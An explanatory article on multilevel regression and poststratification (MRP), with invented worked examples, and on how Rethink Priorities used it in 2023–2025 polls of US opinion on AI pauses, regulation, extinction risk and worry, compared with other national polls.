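# Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) in polls about artificial intelligence

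## What problem does MRP solve, and how does it work?

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating what a population thinks from a survey whose respondents do not mirror that population. Researchers also use it to estimate opinion in parts of the population, such as single US states, where a survey reached few people. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts a person's answer from characteristics such as age, education and state, then averages the predictions, weighting each kind of person by their number in the population. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, calls it the dominant method for estimating public opinion in small subnational units. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that regularly polls the public, has used it since 2023 to estimate what Americans think about artificial intelligence.

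### Too few respondents, and the wrong mix

A national poll of ordinary size includes too few people from most states to measure opinion there precisely. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults for Rethink Priorities. If a poll of that size were a simple random sample, a national percentage near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points. But it would average only 48 people per state, counting the District of Columbia as a state, and the margin for a state with 48 respondents would be about 14 points. The margin would be much larger in small states. Wyoming has under 0.2% of the country's adults, so the poll would include about four people there, too few for a useful estimate.

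Real samples are not simple random draws either. Many online polls use an opt-in sample, meaning people who volunteered for a panel, and volunteers can differ from the target population (here, all US adults) in age, education, politics and other ways. A larger sample does not correct these differences. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a mail-in election poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, who won only Maine and Vermont. Its respondents were mostly car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers. Telephone polls of randomly chosen numbers once avoided this problem, but *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports that their response rates fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. At such low rates, the people who respond are also, in a sense, volunteers.

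### Survey weighting and its limits

Pollsters usually deal with the wrong mix by survey weighting: they count some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Graduates make up 60% of a sample, and 40% of them support some policy. Non-graduates make up the other 40%, and 60% of them support it. The raw figure is

```
0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 60% = 48%
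```

Suppose only 35% of the population are graduates. Keeping opinion within each group as it was and changing only the sizes of the groups gives

```
0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 60% = 53%
```

The second calculation shows majority support for the policy where the first showed minority support, even though people's answers are the same. This method is called poststratification, which means estimating opinion within each group and then averaging the groups by their share of the population. Giving each graduate a weight of 35/60, or 0.58, and each non-graduate a weight of 65/40, or 1.63, would also produce 53%, because the two procedures are the same when there is only one characteristic.

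The two methods differ when there are several characteristics to match. Raking, the common weighting technique, adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time, such as sex, age group or education, and repeats this until the sample matches all of the totals at once. It is convenient because it needs only the separate totals for each characteristic. But Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* that raking on many factors can produce highly variable weights and so unstable estimates.

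Weighting also can't make up for a shortage of respondents in small groups. If a poll has only four respondents in Wyoming, weighting changes how much their answers count but doesn't add any more. Weights that make the national sample match national totals also may not make the Wyoming respondents match Wyoming's population.

Poststratifying on many characteristics at once divides the population into many small cells, where a cell is one combination of characteristics, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree living in Ohio. Two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and 51 states (counting the District of Columbia) already make 1,632 cells, or about one and a half respondents per cell in a poll of 2,444. Many cells would be empty. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff. Averaging the answers in a cell is fair if its respondents resemble a random draw from the people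 in it. That is more believable when cells are narrow, but narrow cells hold too few respondents to average.

### The method step by step

MRP gets round the shortage by replacing the average in each cell with a prediction from a model that uses all the respondents together. For a yes-or-no question the model is a logistic regression:

```
Pr(y = 1) = inverse-logit(b0 + a_age + a_education + ... + a_state)
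```

Here y is one respondent's answer, 1 for support and 0 for anything else, and Pr(y = 1) is the probability of support. The constant b0 sets the overall level. The term a_age has a separate value for each age group, and the sum uses the value for the respondent's group. The terms a_education and a_state work the same way, and the dots stand for similar terms for anything else the survey recorded, such as sex or race. The sum can be any number, so the inverse-logit function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns it into a probability between 0 and 1.

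So far this is ordinary regression. It becomes a multilevel model because the analyst also assumes that the effects of each kind come from a common distribution:

```
a_age   ~ Normal(0, s_age²)
a_state ~ Normal(g × v_state, s_state²)
```

In the first line, the age effects vary around zero with standard deviation s_age. In the second line, v_state is something already known about the state, typically a party's share of the vote at the last presidential election, and g is the slope that links it to opinion on the survey question. The standard deviation s_state measures how far states differ from what their past vote would predict. The fitting procedure estimates g and both standard deviations from the survey. Many models use more information about each state. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, the mean of each state's effect depends on the state's Democratic vote share in 2004, its percentage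 of Evangelicals and Mormons, and its region.

The second step is to compute a predicted level of support, p_c, for every cell c. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that b0 is 0.04 and that the effects are +0.20 for women, −0.10 for ages 25 to 34, −0.04 for a degree and +0.10 for Ohio. The sum is 0.20, and its inverse-logit is 0.55, so the model predicts 55% support among women aged 25 to 34 in Ohio who have a degree. The survey need not have included anyone in that cell, but it must have included enough women, young people and graduates, and some Ohioans.

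Third, the analyst averages the predictions by population. For state s:

```
theta_s = sum(N_c × p_c) / sum(N_c),   over the cells c that lie in state s
```

N_c is the number of people in the target population who belong to cell c, and theta_s is the estimated share of the state's population who support the policy. The counts come from a table called the poststratification frame. Summing over all cells instead of just the state's gives the national figure, and summing over the cells for women gives the figure for women, without refitting the model.

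The formula corrects only for differences between the sample's mix of cells and the population's. It assumes that respondents in each cell hold roughly the same opinions as people in that cell who didn't take the survey. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption "selection within cells."

Analysts usually fit these models with Bayesian methods, which produce many plausible sets of cell predictions instead of one. Applying the third step to each set gives a value for theta_s. The middle of these values is the estimate, and the range that holds 95% of them is the interval.

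Many questions about AI have more than two answers, and the answers often have an order. Elsey and Moss, for instance, asked how likely people thought various outcomes were, on a scale that started at "not at all likely". The usual extension keeps the same sum of effects, now called h and without b0, and adds a series of cut-points t_1, t_2 and so on that divide the scale:

```
Pr(answer is option k or lower) = inverse-logit(t_k − h)
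```

Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each option. In an invented example with four options, h is 0.2 and the cut-points are −0.8, 0.7 and 2.2. The chances of answering at or below the first, second and third options are 27%, 62% and 88%, so the four options have probabilities of 27%, 35%, 26% and 12%. The analyst then averages each option over the population as before. For answers with no natural order, the analyst can also model two yes-or-no questions in sequence. Wang and colleagues first modelled whether a voter supported either major-party candidate, and then which of the two.

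### Partial pooling

The common distribution for the state effects is what makes estimates for small states possible. Its effect is called partial pooling: it pulls a small group's estimate towards what the model predicts for similar groups, and pulls harder the fewer respondents the group has. Gelman and Hill (2007), in *Multilevel linear models*, give a simplified formula for a linear model with no predictors. Rearranged slightly, it reads:

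```
estimate = w × (state average) + (1 − w) × (national average)
w = n / (n + V_within / V_between)
```

Here n is the number of respondents in the state, V_within is the variance of individual answers within a state, and V_between is the variance of true opinion across states.

Imagine that 8 of the 10 respondents in some state support a policy that has 51% support nationally. Let V_within be 0.25, which is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, and let V_between be 0.0025, which corresponds to states differing from each other with a standard deviation of 5 points. These numbers are invented too. The ratio of the variances is 100, so the state's own data get a weight of 10/(10 + 100), or about 0.09, and the estimate is

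```
0.09 × 80% + 0.91 × 51% = about 54%
```

With 400 respondents in the state and the same 80% support, the weight rises to 400/500 and the estimate to about 74%.

| Respondents in the state | Support among them | Weight on the state's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.09 | 54% |
| 400 | 80% | 0.80 | 74% |

The ratio of variances can be read as a number of respondents. In this example, knowing how states in general vary counts as much as interviewing 100 people in the state, so the state's own data get more weight only once there are more than 100 respondents. The number depends heavily on the subject. In Gelman and Hill's example, which uses radon measurements from 919 Minnesota homes across 85 counties, it was only about 5 measurements. Partial pooling still made a difference for Lac Qui Parle, the county with the highest average, which had only two readings. It pulled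 the county's estimate back towards the rest.

Actual MRP differs from this linear formula in a few respects. It works on the logit scale, it estimates the variances together with all the other effects, and it pulls a state's estimate towards what the state's past vote and mix of residents predict, which may differ from the national average. If the past vote in the invented state pointed to 60% support, the same ten respondents and the same variances would give about 62% instead of 54%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the state-level predictor. This seems reasonable with only ten respondents, but it means that an MRP estimate for a thinly sampled state is mostly a prediction about states with a similar past vote and mix of residents.

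### Origins, and a test on Xbox users

Gelman and Little (1997) combined multilevel regression with poststratification in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*. Statisticians already used multilevel models to estimate quantities for small areas, and pollsters already used population counts to correct their samples. Combining the two methods made it possible to divide the population into many more cells than classical methods could handle. Gelman and Little tested the approach on US pre-election polls by comparing its estimates with the results in each state.

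Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, repeated the exercise with polls from 1988 and 1992 and found that the multilevel model did better than the models political scientists more commonly used. They expected it to be used mainly to estimate state opinion on issues, with elections as a way to check its accuracy. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, made the first systematic comparison of MRP with the older practice of combining national surveys and splitting the respondents by state. They used more than 100 surveys about gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well under optimal conditions, which for the older method include having many respondents in every state. A single poll on a new subject cannot provide that many.

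All of this work started from fairly conventional polls, but the study that Rethink Priorities cites for its choice of method used a very unrepresentative sample. For the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign, Wang and colleagues ran a daily opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform, asking people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

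Wang and colleagues sorted the respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party identification, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 cells. Each day's estimate used four days of interviews, about 67,000 on average, so even this very large sample had far fewer interviews than cells. For the frame they needed a source that recorded party and past vote, which the government's Current Population Survey does not fully cover, so they used exit polls of 101,638 voters from the 2008 election. Using 2008 rather than 2012 exit polls limited them to information available before the 2012 election, but it missed four years of change in the electorate.

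On the day before the election, their national estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 51 state-level contests, the average error was 2.5 points and the median error was 1.8. The estimates were close to the 2012 exit poll even for groups that hardly used the platform. They put Obama's support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. Across 149 subgroups defined by two characteristics, the median difference from the exit poll was 2.4 points, with the largest differences in small groups such as liberal Republicans.

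Simple weighting could recover much of the national picture without MRP, but it had drawbacks. Weighting on sex alone would have counted each woman about 15 times as heavily as each man, giving a few unusual respondents a great deal of influence. In a later chapter, *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues raked the same interviews to match demographics, party and past vote. This removed the landslide for Romney, but the raked figures seemed to consistently overstate Obama's support compared with the average of conventional polls. MRP improved on these national estimates and also produced usable state estimates.

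The result may not fully carry over to polls about AI. Goel (2013), in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, acknowledges that the team analysed the data after the election, so these were not forecasts in the strict sense. The sample was also more than a hundred times the size of Elsey and Moss's. And the model could use party identification and past vote, which are unusually strong predictors of how somebody will vote. They may be much weaker predictors of opinion on AI, since Elsey and Moss found that support for a pause on AI research did not shift with political identity. A sample with too many Democrats does no harm on a question where Democrats and Republicans agree, but the model then has less information to distinguish one state from another.

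## Which AI opinion studies have used MRP, and what did they find?

Rethink Priorities has published results from four surveys that asked US adults about AI and used MRP to estimate national opinion. It ran two in 2023, then included AI questions in the first two waves of Pulse, a larger survey about charitable giving, in 2024 and 2025. A search in December 2026 found no third wave of Pulse and no other organisation, in any country, that reported using MRP in an AI poll. The search did not cover polls of single US states, so one of those may have used MRP.

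The last of the four surveys ended in April 2025, and opinion has changed since then. Gallup reports that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a shift along party lines since late 2024.

| Dates | Main AI questions | Respondents analysed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Pause, regulation, extinction, worry | 2,444 |
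| 2–3 June 2023 | Statement on extinction risk, worry | 2,407 |
| July–September 2024 (Pulse Wave 1) | Worry, three stances on AI | 4,890 |
| February–April 2025 (Pulse Wave 2) | Worry, four stances on AI | about 5,600 |

### Samples and models

Respondents to both 2023 surveys came from Prolific, an online pool of people who take paid studies. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for the April survey, so the sample's makeup depended on who signed up. They paid respondents about $0.93 for a five-minute questionnaire and advertised it only as a survey about current attitudes, so people could not choose it out of interest in AI. Of 2,523 participants, 2,444 finished and passed two attention checks.

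Their regression had terms for age, sex, race, household income, education, party identification, state, region and the Republican share of the state's 2020 presidential vote. Two more terms let the effect of sex differ by race and the effect of education differ by age. The June survey adjusted for the same personal characteristics, and Pulse Wave 1 used the same specification as the April survey. All these models include the state, but the reports give estimates only for the country and demographic groups.

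The Census Bureau does not ask people which party they identify with, so Elsey and Moss had to add party to the poststratification frame themselves. They started from the bureau's 2020 American Community Survey, which supplies the number of people with each combination of the other personal characteristics. They then fitted a second multilevel model to the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey, to predict party from those characteristics, and used the predictions to split each cell by party. If a cell held 10,000 people and the model expected 40% of them to be Democrats, 4,000 would go into the Democratic version of the cell. The party counts are therefore estimates, and by April 2023 the data behind them were more than two years old.

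Rethink Priorities recruited respondents for the first wave of *Pulse* through a new source, CloudResearch, a company that draws on several online panels, and set quotas for demographics and political party. It also screened respondents much more heavily than in 2023. Of the 8,034 people who began the survey, 4,890 remained after checks for bots, duplicates, inattention and repeated claims to recognise invented names.

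The AI report from the second wave of Pulse describes its results only as "poststratified". In a companion report on charitable causes from the same wave, Rethink Priorities says that it used MRP for most questions, but used weighted regressions for some with many answer options because MRP takes more computing on those. The first wave also mixed MRP and survey weighting. So "poststratified" means MRP in Pulse, but a few of the published figures may come from weighting.

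### April 2023: a pause, regulation and extinction

The April survey followed an open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause on some kinds of AI research. Elsey and Moss based their question on an earlier YouGov poll but made the wording more neutral. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed, without giving a number, and briefly described other technology leaders' opposing view. They estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The two-to-one margin of support over opposition is a more reliable finding than the majority, because 51% is so close to half.

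Support for regulation was broader. When Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, an estimated 70% said yes and 21% said no.

People supported these measures, but most did not expect a catastrophe. An estimated 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer for both periods.

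Some respondents may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming unhinged or naive. People may be franker about others' beliefs than about their own, so Elsey and Moss also asked respondents to guess what share of the public considered extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both higher than the 9% who considered it that likely themselves. The survey can't show whether respondents slightly understated their own fears or misjudged what others think.

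Rethink Priorities also asked respondents for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic, and climate change and asteroid impacts also ranked above AI. The question recorded only first choices, and in the discussion below the forum version of the study, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that AI could be many people's second choice without the results showing it.

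Views of AI in general were fairly positive. An estimated 48% expected more good than harm from it, and 31% expected more harm than good. Most (72%) worried only a little or not at all about its negative effects in daily life. Two-thirds (67%) thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people.

Elsey and Moss also used regressions to test how these answers were related, controlling for demographics and party. People who expected more harm, worried more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause. Worry was tied more closely to expecting general harm than to expecting extinction or superhuman intelligence. Elsey and Moss suggest that this may be because harms such as job losses are easier to picture than extinction, or because a question about good and harm covers every kind of concern at once.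 These are correlations within one survey, so they don't show that changing somebody's expectations would change their view of a pause.

### June 2023: the statement on extinction risk

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and executives. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a new Prolific sample. It asked every respondent whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied the order of the two questions between respondents.

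Asking about agreement and asking about support gave similar results. An estimated 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. The share in the middle was somewhat larger for support (18%) than for agreement (12%). Rethink Priorities cautions that agreeing with such a statement does not necessarily mean agreeing with any particular policy. Someone might also favour strict rules for AI but object to comparing it with nuclear war.

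This survey also asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, instead of using April's verbal scale. The estimated mean was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero, with a 95% interval of 11.1% to 14.6%. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the mean far above the typical answer, so it would be misleading to report that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction. The median is a better summary, though it is hard to reconcile with April's results, when most people called extinction within 50 years only slightly likely or not likely at all. The two questions covered different periods and used different answer formats, and Rethink Priorities expects answers like these to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

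Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed written explanations from another Prolific sample. Of 1,101 recruits, 342 disagreed with the statement, and two researchers coded their comments by theme. The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more, often climate change. In 23% of comments, people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they said that AI was not a threat yet. These percentages are unweighted and don't use MRP, so they are not population estimates, and the reasons people gave may not be what moved them. But they suggest that some of the 26% who disagreed in the main survey objected to the comparison with other dangers, and that some still thought AI needed watching.

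### Worry from 2023 to 2025

All four surveys asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the effects of AI on themselves and society. This question is the only one in the series that gives a trend across the whole period.

| Worry about AI | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | about 44% | 41% | 37% |
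| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | about 8% | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from under 30% in April 2023 to about 44% two years later, but a majority still worried only a little or not at all. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other published shares.

Rethink Priorities sums up each change with a measure called the probability of superiority. Draw one person at random from each of two surveys, A and B. The measure is the chance that the person from A worries more, counting a tie as half:

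```
PS = Pr(A > B) + 0.5 × Pr(A = B)
```

A value of 50% means that neither group tends to worry more. The shares in the table allow a rough check. Compare a person from the 2024 survey with one from April 2023. The 2024 person worries more in about 43% of such pairs, the two give the same answer in 29%, and the 2023 person worries more in the other 28%. The formula gives

```
0.43 + 0.5 × 0.29 = about 0.58
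```

which matches the published 58%.

Worry in June 2023 had a probability of superiority of 52% over April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For 2025, the probability was 59% over April 2023, 57% over June 2023 and 51% over the 2024 wave, the last with an interval of 50% to 52%. Rethink Priorities calls the rise since 2023 modest but reliable, which seems fair. But it overstates the result when it says that 57% to 59% of adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The measure compares two different people, one from each date, and counts half the ties as greater worry. Calculated from the rounded shares, the person from 2025 is strictly more worried than the person from April 2023 in only about 44% of pairs.

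A more serious problem is that nearly all of the increase falls between June 2023 and the summer of 2024, when Rethink Priorities also switched from Prolific to CloudResearch and began using quotas and heavier screening. Worry barely changed within 2023 or between the two Pulse waves. Prolific users, who do paid tasks online, may well be less worried about AI than other people of the same age, education and party, and MRP does not correct for that kind of selection within cells. The increase may well be real, since ChatGPT and news about AI spread widely in that year. But the surveys don't show how much of it came from the change of panel. Asking both panels the same question in the same month would have largely settled this.

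### Stances on AI

Respondents to the first wave of Pulse also rated how far they agreed with three positions in the public debate about AI. One was that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity, so it called for research, oversight, and perhaps regulation or a pause. Another was that ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy deserved more attention than speculative harms. The third was that developers should speed AI up to gain its benefits instead of worrying about risks. The second wave repeated these and added a version of the ethics statement that didn't mention speculative harms. About 2,800 respondents saw the statements in 2025, and each saw only one of the two ethics statements.

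| Stance (2025) | Mean agreement, from −3 to +3 |
|---|---|
| Ethical problems are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Accelerate AI development | −0.3 |

Little had changed since 2024, apart from a very slight rise in agreement with acceleration. In the first wave, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 73% of adults agreed more with each of the two risk-focused statements than with acceleration. This figure is also a probability of superiority, so it probably includes half of the people who rated both statements the same.

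The public apparently sees no conflict between concern about extinction and concern about bias, although activists focused on each have often treated each other as rivals. In 2024, agreement with the danger statement correlated at 0.49 with agreement with the statement that put ethics ahead of speculation, even though the second appears to play down the first. Rethink Priorities reads this as a general tendency to be concerned about AI. The 2025 results fit that reading, since the ethics statement drew more agreement once it no longer belittled other risks. However, the danger statement combines a prediction with remedies ranging from research to a pause, so we cannot infer from a mean of 1.2 which remedy people had in mind.

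People can also agree that AI is dangerous without ranking it above other problems. Pulse asked half of its respondents to rate the importance of ten causes and the other half to rate whether donors should give money to them. In 2025, AI risk scored 1.1 for donations on a scale from −3 to +3, tied with nuclear weapons for last, while cancer research scored 2.4. Importance ratings ranged from 7.4 to 8.9 out of 10, with AI risk in the lower half of the list.

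### Differences by sex, age and party

The gap between men and women is the most consistent difference in the series. In April 2023, women were more likely than men to support both a pause and regulation, and men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Men were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. In both Pulse waves, women agreed more with the statements about risk and rejected acceleration more firmly, and in 2025 they also worried more.

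Age has a less obvious pattern. Older adults were the most supportive of a pause in April 2023, but they were less likely to think that AI might cause extinction and more doubtful that it would ever surpass human intelligence. Women were also more sceptical than men about AI surpassing people. So the groups keenest on slowing AI down did not have the highest expectations of it. This is consistent with the finding that people who feared extinction were more likely to support a pause, because that analysis controlled for age and sex. But it suggests that many older people and women had other reasons for caution.

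In June 2023, disagreement with the CAIS statement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, though most of them still supported it. Concern about other problems may be one reason. In written comments, 43% of the younger half of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) reported that every age group leaned against accelerating AI, older adults most strongly. By 2025, people aged 18 to 24 leaned slightly in favour of acceleration.

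Differences between the parties varied by question. In April 2023, Democrats favoured FDA-like regulation more than Republicans or independents did, but they were no more favourable to a pause. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. Asked about the likeliest cause of extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Democrats chose climate change far more often, which probably explains the gap more than views on AI do. In the 2024 wave, Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk about equally as a cause, and Rethink Priorities concluded that safety proposals might win support from both. The 2025 results give that conclusion less support. Democrats agreed most with the risk statements and were the most worried, followed by independents and then Republicans. Independents were as negative as Democrats about acceleration.

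The 2025 study is inconsistent on race. Its summary lists white adults among the groups who worried more, but according to the main text, non-white respondents worried more. The main text also describes Asian Americans as more worried than white adults, so the error is more likely in the summary, but neither version is safe to quote. In the 2024 findings on the stances, white adults were more opposed to acceleration than Asian, Black or Hispanic adults, while concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms was about the same in every group.

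## How do the results compare with other polls, nationally and by state?

Elsey and Moss modelled many of their April 2023 questions on earlier polls, to see whether the results would hold up with different wording and respondents. The pause question came from YouGov, a commercial pollster. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April, soon after the open letter appeared, and a few days later YouGov tried three versions on a smaller sample. The questions about regulation and about good and harm came from Monmouth University (2023), which polled by telephone in January. The results are fairly close on a pause, less close on regulation, and very far apart on whether AI will do more good than harm.

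| Poll (2023) | Question | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, citing the letter's fears | 20,810 adults | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, three wordings | 1,000 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, weighted | 57–61% support, 19–22% oppose |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Pause, with views from both sides | 2,444 adults, opt-in, MRP | 51% support, 25% oppose |
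| Monmouth University, January | Federal agency like the FDA | 805 adults, random telephone sample, weighted | 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Nearly the same | As above | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Monmouth University, January | Good or harm, three options | As above | 9% more good, 41% more harm, 46% equal |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Good or harm, more options | As above | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% equal |

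### A pause and regulation

YouGov's first question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. To test whether this had inflated support, YouGov randomly gave each respondent in the second poll one of three versions. Support was 57% for a version without arguments, 61% for the original wording, and 60% for a version that added the critics' case. (Elsey and Moss give the range as 58% to 61%, probably because of rounding.) YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 333 people answered each version, so a difference of up to 7 points between two versions could easily be due to chance. The experiment makes a large effect of wording unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

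Support for the original wording was 8 points lower in the second poll, a larger difference than between any two of the three versions. The second poll came a few days later, covered only citizens, and asked about a pause after a series of questions about human extinction, which might have been expected to raise support.

Elsey and Moss's estimate of 51% is 9 points below the result from YouGov's balanced version, and they suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the gap. Their respondents could also choose a neutral answer, but this explains little of the gap, because 24% were neutral or unsure, compared with about 20% who took no side in YouGov's version. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in Elsey and Moss's estimates and 75% in YouGov's version.

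In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" and 25% opposed it, which is close to Rethink Priorities' result. AI Impacts, a research group that includes the poll in a list of 2023 polls, describes the institute as an advocacy organisation that favours caution, and warns that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda. But YouGov's own polls found more support for a pause than Rethink Priorities did, so this comparison gives no sign that Rethink Priorities exaggerated support.

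The 15-point gap on regulation is harder to explain. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance alone is an unlikely cause, and the two questions were nearly identical. Excluding people who didn't know widens the gap to about 20 points. The open letter and its publicity came between the two polls and may have raised support. The samples also differed. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favoured the agency, compared with just under half of older adults, so selection within cells could matter if older Prolific users are keener on regulation than other people their age.

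Elsey and Moss also cite a November 2022 poll of 2,050 adults by Harris and MITRE, a nonprofit, in which 82% supported government regulation of AI. This proposal is much broader, because someone can want rules for AI without wanting an agency that approves it as the FDA approves drugs. The 82% therefore doesn't contradict either of the lower figures.

### Good and harm

Elsey and Moss say the question of good and harm is where their results differ most from those of earlier polls. They suggest several possible causes.

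One difference is how Monmouth described AI. Its interviewers defined it as the ability of machines to carry out human-like thought, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". They then asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop" such computers. Elsey and Moss point out that this wording may bring to mind hostile or frightening machines. It also presents AI as something that doesn't exist yet, so respondents may not have been thinking of software they already used.

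The answer options also differed. Monmouth offered three, while Elsey and Moss let people choose degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to pick "equal". This could explain why the middle group was 46% in Monmouth's poll and 19% in Elsey and Moss's. But even if all 27 points of that difference had moved to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would have risen only to 36%. Elsey and Moss's estimate of the share expecting more harm was also 10 points lower, which the finer options don't obviously explain.

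The difference in dates probably doesn't explain the gap. Monmouth asked the same question in 2015 and found 11% expecting more good and 42% more harm, almost the same as in 2023, so opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 39 points in under three months. Monmouth's smaller sample can't account for a gap that large either. The kind of sample might explain part of it, because people who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with technology than people who answer a telephone poll. People may also answer a live interviewer differently from an online form.

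The two polls differed in description, answer options, date, sample and interview method, so the difference between their results shows only the combined effect. These causes may also interact. For example, an unsettling description might push people to "equal" on a short scale and to "slightly more harm" on a longer one. An experiment could separate some of the causes by randomly assigning respondents to see the Monmouth description or none, and to choose from three options or a longer list. Running it on both Prolific and a random sample in the same week would also show how much the choice of sample matters.

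### Extinction and worry

Wording also helps explain why some polls seem to show far more fear of extinction than Elsey and Moss found. In YouGov's second poll, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race, but the question set no time limit. Elsey and Moss's figures were 9% for extinction within 10 years and 22% within 50.

Naming a specific danger can raise concern too. Early in the same poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it, and 46% that AI would. Logically, nobody should be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause. In Monmouth's poll, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. This is compatible with Elsey and Moss's much lower figure for worry in daily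 life, since people can consider a danger serious when asked about it but rarely think about it otherwise.

The polls differ on age, however. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, which fits the age pattern in Elsey and Moss's survey. Monmouth's telephone poll found the opposite: 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. The difference could come from question wording or from the kind of older person who joins an online panel. Claims about which age group fears AI most are therefore less certain than the national figures.

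### National opinion in 2026

The best current benchmarks come from panels whose organisers recruit members at random instead of accepting volunteers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Pew has asked this question every year since 2021. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Because the question measures the balance between two feelings, we can't tell from the flat national figure whether the rise in daily worry that Rethink Priorities measured was real.

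The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Most respondents took part in both. In the later survey, 18% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 10 years, 39% a negative one, and 35% equal amounts of both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second. Neither this change nor the change in expected impact was statistically significant. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose clearly, from 49% to 61%.

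Pew found a similar result in a February survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, but 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Many of the people who want more regulation therefore probably doubt that it will work.

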